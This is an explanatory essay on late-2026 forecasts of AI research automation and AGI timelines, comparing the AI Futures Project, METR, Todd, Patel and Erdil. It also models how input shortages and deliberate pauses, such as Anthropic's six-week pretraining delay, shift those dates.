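The group's dates have moved a lot in a short time. In April 2026 Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's date fell in the period when Todd expects inputs to tighten, so a slowdown could have mattered a lot. Earlier that year, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute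 and staff to reduce the pace further, before counting AI's help.

By November the forecast included almost no slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

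The main reason was METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7x speedup from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. In the simulations that match this speedup, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

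These methods agree partly because most of them use data from Anthropic, much of it from the same few months. If the true speedup in overall progress were only 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, the case for 2027 would be much weaker. When a model gave an observation a 4% chance, either the model or the observation could be wrong. The authors could not firmly establish why their model had missed it.

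*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by a METR researcher in February 2026, gives a more cautious estimate, with a median of late 2032 for AI doing more than 99% of AI research. It assumes that compute keeps growing at its current rate. If progress slowed at the start of 2029, the remaining four years would take 1.6 to 3.1 times as long, which would move the median to between 2035 and 2041. That range is too late if AI is already doing much of the research by 2029, because AI labour would offset part of the slowdown.

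### The yearly chance of AGI

A slowdown also changes how likely AGI is to arrive in any given year. Suppose AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 tenfold increases. If effective compute grows 12x a year, it covers 1.08 of those increases a year, so the chance of AGI in the first year is 1.08/12, or 9%.

After four years without AGI, AI has covered 4.3 steps and 7.7 remain. The chance in the fifth year is then

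steps covered in the year / steps remaining

| Pace in the fifth year | Steps covered | Chance of AGI that year |
|---|---|---|
| 12x, the old pace | 1.08 | 14% |
| 4.7x, only compute slows | 0.67 | 8.7% |
| 2.2x, algorithms slow in proportion | 0.35 | 4.5% |

If progress continues at a constant pace, the yearly chance of reaching AGI rises over time, because each year without AGI rules out some of the possible requirements for it. A slowdown to 2.2x cuts that chance by two thirds. With the end of 2026 as the starting point, the slowdown moves the median date for AGI from mid-2032 to late 2035.

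The probabilities depend heavily on the assumption of 12 steps. With six steps, the fifth-year chances are 64% at the old pace and 21% at the slower one. With 24, they are 5.5% and 1.8%. With 12 steps and a one in four chance that no amount of effective compute in that range is enough, they are 9% and 3%. In every case, the chance at the old pace is about three times the chance at the slower one, because the ratio depends only on how many steps AI covers in a year.

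The ratio would change if AGI depended on a particular discovery. Suppose the chance of making that discovery each year is proportional to the number of experiments researchers run. After the slowdown, they would still run more experiments each year than the year before, so the chance would keep rising. If the idea were still missing in 2035, researchers would be more likely to find it that year than they had been in 2028, even though inputs grew much faster in 2028.

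The history of AI gives some support to counting research inputs in tenfold steps. Todd observes that new drivers of progress, such as reasoning models, have appeared every one or two years, and more fundamental advances, such as the Transformer, about every ten. Research inputs have grown enormously since 2010, so large advances should have become far more frequent if discoveries came in proportion to the number of experiments. This evidence is limited, though, because there have been only a few large advances and people disagree about which ones count.

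Forecasters' probabilities imply a smaller fall than the example does. In August Brendan Halstead, a co-author at the AI Futures Project, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. This works out to a chance of about 24% a year until 2030 and, if it has not arrived by then, about 13% a year until 2035.

Todd gives 40% to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, and 30% to a medium one, in which this happens later but before 2036. If the fast scenario covers the years through 2029, the yearly chance of these effects, given that they have not yet happened, falls from about 15% in those years to 11% afterwards. In the medium scenario, AI could be close by 2029, and Todd thinks an automated coder would then still be likely in the early 2030s. In the 12-step example, the only evidence about how close AI is comes from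 the fact that it has not arrived.

### Forecasters' dates in late 2026

The remaining 30% of Todd's probability covers everything else, including a long scenario in which AI masters clearly defined tasks but not long, poorly defined ones. Todd says these estimates can change by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

The well-known sceptic Dwarkesh Patel used to argue that AI could not do most jobs until it could keep learning from experience, as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics.

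Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil had already doubted that AI could accelerate its own research for long without much more computing power.

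| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI already speeds up research at Anthropic |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Rapid progress in mathematics |
| Todd | 40% within a few years, 30% later but before 2036 | Trends continue until about 2028, then inputs tighten |
| METR's simpler model | Median of late 2032 for automating AI research | Current growth in compute continues |
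| Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation | Doubt about self-sustaining progress without more compute |

The milestones differ, so the dates are not directly comparable. AI could automate AI research several years before it automates everything else, and full automation may include physical work.

The forecasters differ most on whether AI's success in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, will carry over to other work. If AI research is similar enough to those fields, AI can automate it before growth in inputs slows, then use the extra research to fix its remaining weaknesses. If AI's judgement about experiments improves much more slowly, as the rejected papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues suggest it might, AI progress will still require many more people and chips in 2029.

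People can also change their minds quickly. Dean, who co-wrote the November update, had earlier called the scenario in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* "a very central story" of how AI might develop. In it, AI companies spend the late 2020s competing for users and data, and a superhuman coder arrives in 2032. Less than a year of strong results moved Dean's forecast to 2027, and a year of weak results could presumably make it later again.

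### Slowdowns that companies choose

All these calculations concern slowdowns caused by scarce inputs. Companies and governments can also slow AI deliberately. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Todd's probabilities leave out a major pause. Expecting either is a reason to use later dates.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei may extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address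 security* (Johnson, 2026).

A delay like this barely affects the inputs to research. Anthropic keeps its chips, continues its smaller experiments and can start in January with more computing power. If its computing power grows 4x a year, it will have about 17% more after six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this modeled estimate may be slightly too low.

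*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work. They are about 2% of its staff, but a larger share of the people who improve its models. If the move lasts, it could matter more than the six-week delay.

Restricting the use of new models in research has a larger effect because it weakens the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei has also suggested a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

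| Deliberate delay | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and they assume the waiting period applies the whole time AI is taking over research. The second row also assumes the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Both delays are far shorter than the three or four years that a forced slowdown could add to progress that would otherwise take two years.

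A company or government can end a delay it chose at any time, but a shortage of lithography machines lasts until suppliers build more. If only one company delays, its rivals can also continue. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Longer delays would therefore need agreement among companies or countries. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries. That is more than a decade later than the group's own forecast, and a far longer delay than any chip shortage would cause if AI research does become self-sustaining in 2027.
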